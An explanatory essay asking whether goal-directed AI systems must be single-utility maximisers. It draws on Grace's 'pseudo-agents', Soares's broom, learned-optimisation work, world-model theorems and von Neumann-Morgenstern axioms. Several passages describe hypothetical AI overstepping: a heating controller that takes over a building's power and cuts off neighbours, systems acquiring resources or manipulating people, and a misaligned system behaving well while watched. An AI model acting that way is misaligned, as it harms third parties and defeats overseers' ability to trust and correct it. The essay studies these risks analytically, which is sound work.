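# Goal-directed behaviour in AI systems without a single global utility function

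## What it means to pursue a goal, and what it means to maximise utility

A system is goal-directed, in the behavioural sense, if it fairly reliably brings about some outcome across varied circumstances, regardless of its internal workings. A thermostat meets this definition to a small degree, while a chess engine meets it more fully, as does an AI agent that browses the web, writes code and carries out multi-step projects. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a much stricter concept called the expected utility maximiser. Such a system assigns a number to every possible outcome and always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average of these numbers, or acts as if it did.

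Writers on the risks of advanced AI often treat pursuing a goal and maximising utility as the same thing. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, defines goal-directedness as behaviour that comes close to maximising some objective. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes agents, very roughly, as systems that have goals and beliefs and do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. Grace (2022) distinguished the two ideas in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which lists gaps in the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival.

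Grace argues that a system can reliably bring about an outcome without taking every effective opportunity to do so, and without judging everything, in every situation, by one consistent evaluation. Grace uses the name "pseudo-agents" for machines that push towards a goal without being utility maximisers. The two requirements are separate, because a system could judge everything by a single standard and still pass up an opportunity to bring about the outcome if that standard also counts other things.

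### Policies, outcomes and expected utility

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) defines a policy as a rule, possibly random, for choosing a system's next action based on everything the system has observed and done so far. A policy can be as simple as "run the heater below 20 degrees", or too complex to write down in a sentence, like the input-output behaviour of a large neural network.

An outcome is what results. It can be a snapshot, such as a warm room at eight in the morning, or a whole history of events. A utility function assigns one number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank better. When an action might lead to several outcomes, the maximiser needs an average. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces the idea with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4), or £3.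 Expected utility replaces pounds with utilities, and objective chances with the agent's own degrees of belief:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s), summed over all states s

Here *a* is an action, *s* is a possible state of the world, P(s) is the probability the agent gives to *s*, and U(a, s) is the utility of the outcome if the agent takes *a* in *s*. The maximiser computes this sum for each action and chooses the action with the largest sum.

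The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows this with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. In one case, walking dry and unburdened is worth 10, carrying the umbrella 5 and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now better, with an expected utility of 4.4 against 4. A maximiser therefore needs a measure of how much better each outcome is than the others, precise enough to weigh against risk.

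### A heating controller

For example, a controller might have the job of making a room warm by morning. It can run the heater, run the heater and shut the window, or take over the whole building's power supply, which keeps the heater at full strength despite wind or overload. Four states of the world are possible.

| Action | Calm night (95%) | Windy night (2%) | Overloaded supply (2.9%) | Broken heater (0.1%) | Chance of a warm room |
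|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the heater | warm | cold | cold | cold | 95% |
| Also shut the window | warm | warm | cold | cold | 97% |
| Take over the power supply | warm | warm | warm | cold | 99.9% |

One version of the controller follows a fixed rule of running the heater whenever the temperature is below 20 degrees. It uses no probabilities and compares no options. The room is warm on 95 nights in 100, which is reliable by most standards, but on a windy night the rule leaves the window open. Its success depends on its surroundings staying as the designer expected. Levine gives the extreme case of a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the temperature drops, it turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. To keep succeeding after that kind of rewiring, a system would need a world model, an internal representation that predicts the results of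 its actions.

A second version chooses between two actions that its programmer has entered, running the heater with the window open and running it with the window shut. The program estimates the chance of a warm room for each and takes the better one. It shuts the window, which gives a 97% chance of a warm room. This program does maximise, but only over two options. It never turns down the power supply, because that action is not on its list. If the programmer added it, the same code would select it.

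The third version is a maximiser that values only warmth. It assigns a utility of 1 to a warm room and 0 to a cold one, so the expected utilities are 0.95, 0.97 and 0.999, and it takes over the power supply because that option scores highest. The calculation leaves out the other tenants, whose flats go dark. Taking over the supply beats shutting the window by 2.9 percentage points, but a lead of a thousandth of a point would have been enough.

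The nearest published parallel is the enchanted broom in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017). Soares gave this talk while head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to direct advanced AI toward intended goals. The broom must fill one cauldron and earns no extra credit for doing more. But if it is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will still use them to raise that probability, because the cauldron may leak or "full" may mean slightly above the brim. Soares attributes the problem to an objective that omits things its author cares about, and to the instruction to maximise the expected score, which makes a bounded task open-ended.

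No physical machine could carry out the third version exactly. Levine considers the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback, since an exact maximiser would have to weigh an exponentially large space of possible futures. Soares calls the realistic procedure "sorta-argmax", after "argmax", the mathematical term for the option with the highest score. The machine looks through actions for as long as its resources allow and outputs one that scores relatively high. A real maximiser is therefore something like the short-list program, except that it extends the list itself, and its behaviour depends a good deal on how far it does so.

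### Computing expected utility, and acting as if

Bales distinguishes two meanings of the claim that a system maximises expected utility. The system might hold explicit probabilities and utilities, calculate the expected utility of each option and choose the option with the highest. Or its choices might merely match those of a system that did this. For example, a controller could look up each thermometer reading in a table of best responses calculated in advance. It would act as if it maximised expected utility without doing the calculation itself. Decision theorists mostly mean the weaker claim. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* presents expected utility as a way of assessing what decision procedures produce, not as a procedure that anyone has to follow.

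*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes a related distinction based on a system's internal workings. It defines an "optimiser" as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because its designer, rather than the cap itself, did the searching.

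The as-if claim is also true of almost any system unless we restrict what counts as a utility function. Hubinger and colleagues use "behavioural objective" for whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimise, and note that even a brick arguably has one, which scores 1 for doing exactly what the brick does and 0 for anything else. The fixed heating rule perfectly maximises a utility function of that kind, one that rewards running the heater when the room is below 20 degrees but gives no reward for a warm room. Saying that a system acts like a maximiser is informative only if we specify beforehand what the utility function may be about, such as warmth, money or the state of the building. *The Veto Variable* concedes part of this, acknowledging that the measure of goal-directedness it relies on shows only that some objective fits the behaviour, not that the objective belongs to the agent.

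Philosophers have made a similar point about people. Theorems show that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be represented as an expected utility maximiser. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same person can also be represented as having incoherent degrees of belief and failing to maximise expected utility, and the mathematics does not determine which description is correct.

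Bales argues that, for predicting behaviour, it makes no difference whether a system computes expected utilities or only acts as if it did. That is right if the system acts that way in every situation. But an observer sees only some situations and has to guess about the rest, and the right guess can depend on how the system works inside. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to head for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a maze with a blue door and a red object that is not a door. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that the problem gets worse as systems become more capable, because a system with the wrong objective may find it useful to behave well.

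### Three readings of a passed-up opportunity

Suppose a controller runs the heater all night but leaves the window open, even though shutting it would make a warm room more likely. Its evaluation may give some weight to fresh air, or its world model may contain no link between windows and temperature. Levine makes the general point that, without further assumptions, behaviour alone cannot reveal both a system's goal and its model of the world, because many pairings of the two produce the same behaviour. A missed opportunity has at least three explanations, and researchers who run experiments on people, animals and AI systems have to distinguish between them.

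The system may not have seen the option. Economists meet this problem when they infer preferences from purchases. *Revealed Attention*, by Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, gives the example of someone who looks only at the first page of search results and picks the best item there. The item they would have liked most may be on the second page, so their choice does not show that they preferred the chosen item to that one. The short-list controller is in the same position with the power supply. A system can also consider an option but mispredict what it would do.

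A system that fails at a goal because it lacks the ability can look as if it isn't pursuing the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and judges a model against what it could achieve by using its abilities in full. By this definition, a system that measures badly but does its best with those measurements can be fully goal-directed. This is narrower than the behavioural sense, which is based on reliable results.

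A system may also decline an opportunity because something else it values outweighs it. Suppose the maximiser values a warm room at 100 and a cold one at 0, but subtracts 3 for stale air when the window is shut and 50 for cutting off the neighbours. Running the heater alone now scores 95, shutting the window scores 97 − 3 = 94, and taking over the supply scores 99.9 − 50 = 49.9. The controller therefore runs the heater and does nothing else, as the fixed rule does. It has a utility function covering every outcome in the example and maximises it without error, yet it declines two effective ways of making the room warmer. Declining an opportunity is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a system lacks a utility function. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles set limits of this kind, such as that making money is good, but not by fraud. A designer could write such a limit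 into a utility function as a heavy penalty or build it as a rule that no benefit can override, and the system would ordinarily behave the same way with either.

The remaining possibility is that the system's choices follow no consistent evaluation. It takes an opportunity in one situation and leaves it in another, though the situations don't differ in anything it could plausibly value. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports behaviour that looks like this in a neural network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The network forms plans, and the researchers worked out much of how it does so. Yet slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, or moving the player by one square, sometimes changes which plan it picks, in ways that don't track which plan is best. The researchers cannot yet explain this, so there may be a reason they haven't found.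 For now, the case suggests that a system can plan its way to a goal while details that should be irrelevant affect its route.

Random variation makes it harder to tell whether an agent's choices come from a single utility function. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), a study of the beliefs of language models, suggests that exact maximisation may be too strict a model of an agent, and allows choices that only tend towards higher expected utility. In one version, the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its expected utility. Under this rule, the controller that values only warmth, with a warm room worth 50 units, takes over the power supply on about 76% of nights. On the other nights it passes up the best option, even though its utility function has not changed. A single refusal is not enough to distinguish this controller from one that has no consistent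 way of evaluating outcomes, but a long record is, because the frequencies of its choices will follow their expected utilities.

Experimenters can get further by changing the situation. If the agent overlooked an option, pointing it out should change the choice. If something outweighed the option, the choice should change once the option's benefit passes a definite threshold. Levine describes this technique for a doctor-like agent choosing between two treatments: vary the probability that each one works, note where the agent switches, and solve for the estimates it must be using. In the heating example, a controller that subtracts 3 points for stale air will shut the window once the chance of wind passes 3%, while the fixed rule will leave it open even in a gale. The same penalty should then appear in other choices that involve stale air. If the controller shuts the window one night to gain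 two points but leaves it open the next night, when shutting it would gain ten, no fixed penalty fits both nights. A utility function could still fit both if it valued outcomes differently on different nights. The formalism allows this, so the test works only if the experimenter has decided in advance which differences count.

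## Does reliable success require taking every opportunity? Thought experiments and theorems

The usual case for catastrophic risk from AI has three parts: superhuman AI systems will have goals, most goals they might have would be disastrous, and the systems will be capable enough to achieve them. Grace observes that the second part depends on utility maximisation. Anyone who acts on every chance of getting a result has a reason to control anything that could affect it, and so comes into conflict with others who need the same resources. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. The two wishes are compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but the two people are rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy.

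A system inclined towards an outcome need not have an interest in whatever helps to bring it about, so different goals need not lead to the same behaviour. This follows from Grace's distinction between reliability and maximisation, since consistent adherence to one evaluation is, she writes, "not a law of physical systems".

The argument is valid, but it leaves a reliable system some choice, as the heating controller from the previous section shows. The controller's best option, the power supply, gives a 99.9% chance of a warm room. If we call a controller reliable when it achieves at least 95% of the best possible chance, it needs 94.9%, and running the heater alone is enough because that gives 95%. If we require 97% of the best, it must also shut the window, and if we require 99%, it must use the power supply. Requiring reliability forces a system to take an opportunity only when the standard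 is strict enough to rule out every gentler option.

### From thermostats to mining empires

Grace describes a spectrum that starts with a thermostat, then a thermostat with a better algorithm, then one that controls the windows intelligently. A system far along the spectrum seeks out every worthwhile way of keeping a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, including upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. She thinks humans may not be very far along but already resemble maximisers enough to be alarming. She also doubts that a single spectrum captures all the differences, since a system's tendency to make itself more consistent may have little to do with how consistent it already is. The size of the option list, which distinguished the short-list controller from the maximiser, looks like another separate dimension.

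Grace thinks there is plausibly a large space of weak pseudo-agents between the thermostat and the human. These systems make an outcome much more likely without searching for new ways to reach it or making themselves more consistent. Her example is a machine built from a huge number of IF-THEN reflexes, which give each part a direction to move in every state. If its body is in the hallway, it moves north, and if its body is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs, it raises its hands to its waist. A designer could choose the reflexes so that, within some setting, the machine tidies the house fairly consistently.

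This machine has no process for planning how to get a tidy house, so there is no reason to expect it to find strange new methods or to succeed in a house with a different layout. There is also no pressure on it to become more of a maximiser, unless some of its reflexes happen to lead it to redesign itself. Grace expects that people could build such a machine to tidy a house or run a social media account.

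### How far reflexes can go

A machine of this kind needs a response for every situation that it distinguishes. If it registers 10 yes-or-no features, such as whether a window is open or a cup is on the table, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and an engineer could write out a response to each. With 40 features there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, and at one entry a second the engineer would need roughly 35,000 years. A trillion yes-or-no responses would still fit on an ordinary hard drive. But 300 features give more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 400 features, one per pixel. Compression helps, but *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that even an optimally encoded table keeps growing with the number of entries, and that a large enough table needs a longer program than one that computes the function.

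Grace's rules are already more compact than a full table. "If in the hallway, move north" uses one feature and ignores the other 39, so it covers about 550 billion situations. The rule can stay this simple only if the other features don't matter. If a child might be sitting in the hallway, it needs an exception, and a house could require a great many exceptions.

A neural network can learn how to respond without storing a separate entry for each situation. Training adjusts a fixed number of parameters until the network responds well to the examples, and it then also responds to situations outside those examples. Consider the rule "turn on the heater if more than half of 40 sensors read cold". A lookup table for this rule has 1.1 trillion entries, but the rule fits on one line of code, and a network could learn a good approximation from a few thousand examples. The number of possible situations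 therefore rules out writing reflexes one by one, but a large learned system that reacts to its surroundings without searching through plans is still possible. Grace guessed in 2022 that machine learning mostly produced systems of roughly that kind, but said she didn't know.

An online discussion titled *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* includes the argument that such pattern-matching fails where the best response doesn't lie between responses the system has already learned. For example, two mazes can be identical except for one wall thirty steps away, and that wall can determine whether the correct first turn is left or right. A system that copies the response from the most similar maze will often choose the wrong turn, so it needs some way to work out where each turn leads. Training can produce this ability without anyone designing it in, as the Sokoban network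 described earlier shows.

Researchers have tried to turn the issue into a mathematical question. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* takes its version from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. As it stands, the question is badly under-specified. The usual example of the behaviour without the architecture is a giant lookup table, but somebody has to fill in the table. If filling it in correctly took a search through possible plans, the search happened earlier and somewhere else, as it did with the bottle cap, whose designer did the searching.

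### Objectives that nobody can yet achieve

Two critics replied to Grace in October 2022 that the answer depends on how difficult the objective is. They accepted that a machine could drive a car from one place to another without searching for strange routes. But if humanity currently has no way to achieve an objective, a system that reliably achieves it must, almost by definition, be using a method that nobody knew. The critics expected most such methods to involve steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people, whether or not the system maximises a utility function.

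They also expected people to keep setting harder objectives. For example, an AI system might place advertisements well enough to win an election, but once the other party has one too, the objective becomes beating an opponent with the same tool, which is harder. They thought it would not help to build a system that only suggests plans for people to carry out, because the people and the system together would pursue the goal.

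This reply's central near-tautology is sound, and for many hard objectives it rules out weak pseudo-agents, which by definition don't look for new routes. But it applies to fewer objectives than it seems to, since some are beyond us only because they involve too much work. For example, people can't inspect every bridge in a country every night, but a large enough fleet of reflex machines could, using a familiar routine for each inspection.

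A system can also find new routes to a goal while choosing from a narrow set of actions. A program can prove an open conjecture using only permitted steps of proof. A chess engine finds moves that no grandmaster has considered, but it never evaluates bribing the opponent because it searches only legal chess moves. Both systems search hard for new routes and leave a vast number of real-world opportunities unused.

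| Objective | What makes it hard | Does success need new routes? | Which argument fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a house, heat a room | Little, if the surroundings stay stable | No | Grace's |
| Inspect every bridge every night | The amount of work | No, only more of the usual routine | Grace's |
| Prove an open conjecture | No known proof, but a fixed set of permitted steps | Yes, within that set | Each in part |
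| Prevent all disease, win an election against a rival's AI | No known method, and almost any kind of action might help | Yes, probably of many kinds | The critics' |

An objective can move down this table even if its wording stays the same. For example, heating a room is easy until a neighbour who wants it cold starts cutting cables. After that, a fixed set of reflexes will work only until the neighbour finds a trick the designer didn't foresee.

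Even in the bottom row, the reply shows only that a successful system finds some new route, and taking every effective route is a much stronger requirement. A system that develops a vaccine for every disease might refuse to test any of them on people without their consent and still succeed, but more slowly. Neither Grace nor the critics had data on how often such refusals would make a very hard objective unreachable.

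### Side effects and the market

People want goal-directed machines so that they can set an objective and leave the strategy to the machine. Grace accepts that a maximiser would do this more completely than a weak pseudo-agent. But if maximisers tend to cause damage when their owners don't specify exactly what they want, owners have a reason to buy something less strongly goal-directed. She concludes that the market will probably favour a level of agency that gets users much of what they want without side effects that outweigh the benefits. Her evidence, which she calls minor, is anecdotal. For instance, employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways.

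She adds that this level will probably be higher than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the user. In the heating example, suppose a warm room for the night is worth £100 to the tenant. Taking the building's power supply raises the chance of a warm room by 2.9 percentage points, which is worth £2.90 to the tenant. The tenant would choose the milder controller if they had to pay the neighbours even £5 in compensation, but if they paid nothing, they would choose the one that takes the power supply, even if the neighbours lost hundreds of pounds.

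Her claim therefore depends on buyers noticing the side effects and bearing a fair share of them. The two critics doubted that buyers would notice. People might drift into a bad situation without recognising it, or their methods for controlling AI systems might work up to some level of capability and then fail suddenly, in which case no earlier accident would have put buyers off. Competition also weakens her claim, since a party that buys the milder advertising system may lose the election. Grace also described a future in which demand was mostly for systems that turn inputs into outputs, like early text and image generators, without trying to bring anything about. That future now looks unlikely, because companies sell agents that carry out long projects. Her narrower claim, that demand stops well short of full maximisation, could still be true.

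### What a system must know in order to adapt

Grace and the critics argued from examples. Since then, a series of theorems has addressed a related question that can be settled mathematically, namely what a system must know about its environment if it succeeds reliably enough.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, considered an agent that makes a single decision and receives a score. The environment is a network of variables that influence one another, and the agent may observe some of them. Then conditions change. Something outside forces a variable to a new value, or shifts it, or does one of several such things at random. The agent knows which change has occurred but has no chance to retrain. Richens and Everitt require it to stay close to the best possible expected score under every such change σ:

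E[U | agent, σ] ≥ E[U | best policy, σ] − δ

The regret δ is the most that the agent may lose compared with the best policy. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments of this kind, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the score. Unlike correlations alone, a causal model predicts what happens when someone intervenes. The reconstruction is exact when δ is zero, and its errors grow in proportion to δ while δ is small.

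The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a forecaster scores a point for correctly predicting whether a room will be cold, and we want to know the probability *p* that the forecaster assigns to a cold room when someone forces the window open. We announce a lottery in which we make the room cold ourselves with probability *q* and otherwise only force the window open. The total chance of a cold room is then q + (1 − q)p. A good forecaster switches from "warm" to "cold" when this total passes one half, so if the switch comes at q = 0.375, p must be 0.2. Repeating this procedure with other lotteries recovers the rest of the network.

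This theorem covers the forecaster but not the heating controller, because it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its score. Richens and Everitt made this assumption to simplify the proof and expect that others can remove it. The theorem also requires near-perfect adaptation to every local change, which is harder to satisfy. A system that adapts to fewer changes may have learned correspondingly less about causes.

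### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned to agents that act on their environment over many steps. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees which one it is in. Its actions lead from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and every state is reachable from every other. Goals are instructions such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent receives a goal and must achieve a fixed fraction of the best possible success rate, for every goal up to depth *n*:

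P(success | agent) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success | best policy)

This is the same kind of standard as the one applied to the heating controller above, extended from one goal to all of them. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query the agent's policy can then estimate the probability *p* of any transition between states, with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a transition happens half the time and an agent achieves at least 90% of the best success rate, the error in the estimated transition probability is at most about 11 percentage points at depth 51 and about 1 point at depth 5,001. Even if the agent achieves only a tenth of the best success rate on all goals up to depth 5,001, the estimate is still within about 3 points.

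The proof again uses the point where the agent switches goals. Suppose a robot presses a door button that works 30% of the time. We offer it a choice of two goals and make it commit with its first action. The first goal is to get at most *r* openings in ten presses, and the second is to get more than *r*. The second goal is more likely to succeed when *r* is 2 (62% against 38%), and the first when *r* is 3 (65% against 35%). An optimal robot therefore switches goals between those two values, from which we can infer that the button works roughly 27% to 36% of the time. With a hundred presses, the range shrinks to about one percentage point.

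Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal that concerns only the next step even if nothing about the size of the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to lead to the target, but not how likely. Grace's reflex machine can therefore perform perfectly on one-step goals by storing one response for each pair of situation and target. Agents need a model when goals take several steps.

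An agent also needs much less knowledge of its environment to pursue one fixed goal optimally than to pursue a wide range of goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much an optimal policy for one reward function reveals about the environment to someone who knows nothing else about it. With *n* states and *m* actions, it reveals exactly n log₂ m bits, which is also the size of the policy written as a table with one action for each state. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment contains 1,900 independent probabilities.

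### How many mistakes near-optimal success allows

The theorems of 2024 and 2025 assume agents that nearly always do about as well as possible, so how widely they apply depends on how realistic that assumption is. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is very demanding for agents whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal. Unless such an agent is exactly optimal, it will fall below any fixed fraction of the best success rate on some sufficiently deep goal. This is plausible because small shortfalls compound. An agent that succeeds at each step 99% as often as the best policy achieves 37% of the best result over 100 steps and less than 1% over 500.

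That objection weakens the assumption as stated more than it weakens the result. Richens and colleagues' proof uses only about *n* of the either-or goals, and their experiments suggest that some failures have little effect on the result. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as depth increased, at about the predicted rate.

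Lu and colleagues test one transition at a time instead of requiring all-round competence. An online shopping agent, for example, may depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in and submitting the order, and can succeed even if its model of the rest of the site is wrong. For a transition that passes the test, they prove a tighter bound on the model's error than the 2025 bound. With a true probability of one half, a depth of 50 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 4 percentage points instead of 11. However, the test requires the true transition probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent's model is right only where the tester already knows that probability.

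Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxes the assumption differently, by limiting the agent's average regret over a set of test goals and allowing it to choose at random. One of his formulas bears directly on passed-up opportunities. Suppose an agent must bet on one of two complementary outcomes, and the likelier one has probability ½ + *m*. If the agent takes the worse bet with probability *w*, its regret, as a share of the best possible success rate, is

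δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

An agent whose regret is 5% chooses the worse bet about 6% of the time when the odds are 90 to 10, and about 28% of the time when they are 55 to 45. To perform well, an agent must therefore take the opportunities that make a large difference, but it can miss many that make a small one. The standard measures only success at the goal, so an agent could miss those opportunities because it is avoiding harmful side effects, or for no useful reason.

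Agents that choose at random still need knowledge. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that randomise, provided that they achieve more than half of the best success rate, and to environments that the agent sees only in part. It also shows that the theorem holds with a far smaller set of goals. But Nayebi stresses that an agent has to model only what its tasks test. If no goal depends on the difference between two situations, no theorem can show that the agent must tell them apart.

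### A world model is not a utility function

An agent that meets the conditions of these theorems knows how its environment works, and that knowledge doesn't favour any particular goal. Richens and colleagues' agent receives each goal from outside. It uses the same transition probabilities whether it is told to warm the room or cool it. The theorem doesn't determine which it would choose without an instruction, or how it would trade warmth against quiet. Richens and colleagues also leave out the rationality axioms on which the classical theorems about utility depend, and remark that current AI systems don't satisfy those axioms.

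For any one goal, an agent with a δ close to zero nearly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to success and 0 to failure. But the theorem assumes this rather than proving it, and the assumption gives the agent a separate function for each goal instead of one ranking that covers them all. The theorems about money pumps, which are series of trades that exploit inconsistent preferences, address whether competence creates pressure towards a single ranking.

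Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a model of its environment, but they don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan. A gigantic table of reflexes could meet their standard, and the transition probabilities could then be recovered from its entries. The theorems therefore don't rule out building Grace's machine. They do imply that nobody could fill in a table that works for a wide range of many-step goals without knowledge equivalent to a good model of the environment.

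This partly supports Grace's critics. A model that is accurate enough for many goals contains the information needed to work out plans for goals that nobody trained the agent to pursue, including plans that no person has thought of. A broadly competent system therefore has the knowledge it would need to find new plans, though it may not search for them.

### Can anything maximise utility exactly?

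Grace argues that pseudo-agents exist because utility maximisation is computationally intractable, which would make every physical system with goals, including people, a pseudo-agent. She gives no source for the claim of intractability, but complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, supports a qualified version of it.

How hard it is to maximise utility depends on how the problem is described. The controller that values only warmth multiplies and adds twelve numbers, and any problem given as a complete list of actions and outcomes can be solved in one pass through the list. Most real problems are described in a compressed form. Suppose a building has 40 switches and an action is a setting for all of them, so there are again 1.1 trillion possible actions. The utility function is a short list of requirements. Each requirement names positions for three different switches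 and is met if at least one of them is in its named position. A setting scores 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise.

Finding the best action now amounts to solving a logic problem called 3-SAT. A method counts as fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If there were a fast method for 3-SAT, there would be one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Complexity theorists call that possibility P = NP, and most think it is false. If they are right, no fast method maximises utility exactly in every problem of this form, though the argument doesn't establish how slow the best method must be.

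Some limits have been proved without relying on any unproved assumption. No polynomial-time method can play perfect chess on boards of every size. For planning with hidden information and no time limit, no algorithm, however slow, can decide in every case whether some plan's chance of success exceeds a given threshold.

These results concern families of problems as they grow, so they can't show that a particular machine fails at a particular task. The twelve-number controller maximises exactly, and so does a precomputed table of best responses for a small enough world. Grace's conclusion that every physical system with goals must be a pseudo-agent is therefore too strong. A safer version is that no physical system maximises exactly across the full range of problems that could arise.

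Approximation sometimes avoids this difficulty. Finding the purchases that give the greatest total value within a budget is as hard as 3-SAT, but fast methods can come within 1% of the best total, or within any other margin fixed in advance. Approximation helps less with the switches. Setting them at random meets seven-eighths of the requirements on average, and unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee any larger fixed fraction in every case, even when some setting would meet them all.

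In practice, designers get good results by having a system ignore most of its options. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, did this with simulated robot arms that move blocks on a table. A robot whose hand is across the room from a block gains nothing by considering picking it up. When a language model predicted outcomes only for actions that were likely to work, the search had fewer branches and earned higher rewards than a search with a full world model. But in a test where the robot had to stack three blocks with a limited search budget, wrong judgements about which actions were possible led to catastrophic failure, even with a perfect world model.

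Limited computation thus makes a system miss opportunities that are hard to find, which are not necessarily the harmful ones. The building's power supply is easy to find, since any search that reaches the fuse box will come across it, and a rough estimate is enough to show that it beats shutting the window.

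## Must a competent agent have one consistent evaluation? Theorems on rational choice

An agent can know exactly how its environment works and still pursue a different goal each day. Theorems from an older part of decision theory bear on whether competence also pushes an agent towards one ranking of all outcomes. They give conditions under which a single utility function can describe an agent's preferences, and several writers on AI risk have used them to argue that any sufficiently capable system will behave like an expected utility maximiser.

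### Four axioms and a theorem

The best-known of these theorems, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as the 60% chance of getting wet and 40% chance of staying dry in the earlier umbrella example.

A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, and A ≽ B means that it prefers A or is indifferent. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The theorem has four axioms, in which p and q are strictly between 0 and 1.

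| Axiom | In symbols | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B, or B ≽ A, or both | The agent can compare any two lotteries |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Preferences carry over, as "at least as tall as" does |
| Continuity | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C for some p and q | To get the best outcome instead of the middle one, the agent will accept a small enough risk of the worst, but not a large enough one |
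| Independence | If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every p and C | Mixing the same chance of something else into both options doesn't change which is better |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

We can work out an agent's utilities from its choices. Suppose the best outcome is a warm room, the worst is a fire, and a cold room is in between. We assign the warm room a utility of 1 and the fire 0, then offer the agent a choice between a cold room for certain and a gamble that gives a warm room with probability p and a fire otherwise. The agent takes the gamble when p is close enough to 1 and the cold room when p is close enough to 0, and is indifferent at some value in between. If that value is 0.999, the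 cold room has a utility of 0.999. Independence lets us replace every outcome in a complicated lottery with its equivalent gamble, which is why ranking lotteries by their average utility matches the agent's preferences.

Because the theorem is an "if and only if" statement, an agent that breaks even one axiom has no such utility function. But the theorem doesn't prove that any real agent obeys the axioms, or that anything bad happens to one that doesn't.

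### The argument from exploitation

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro tried to supply the missing step in 2007 and 2008. He claimed that expected utility can always represent a system's preferences unless the system has vulnerabilities that make it lose resources for nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the idea in later essays.

The standard illustration is a money pump. In the version in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. If it holds an apple, it will pay a penny to swap it for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for the original apple. The agent ends up where it started with a sure loss of three pence, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

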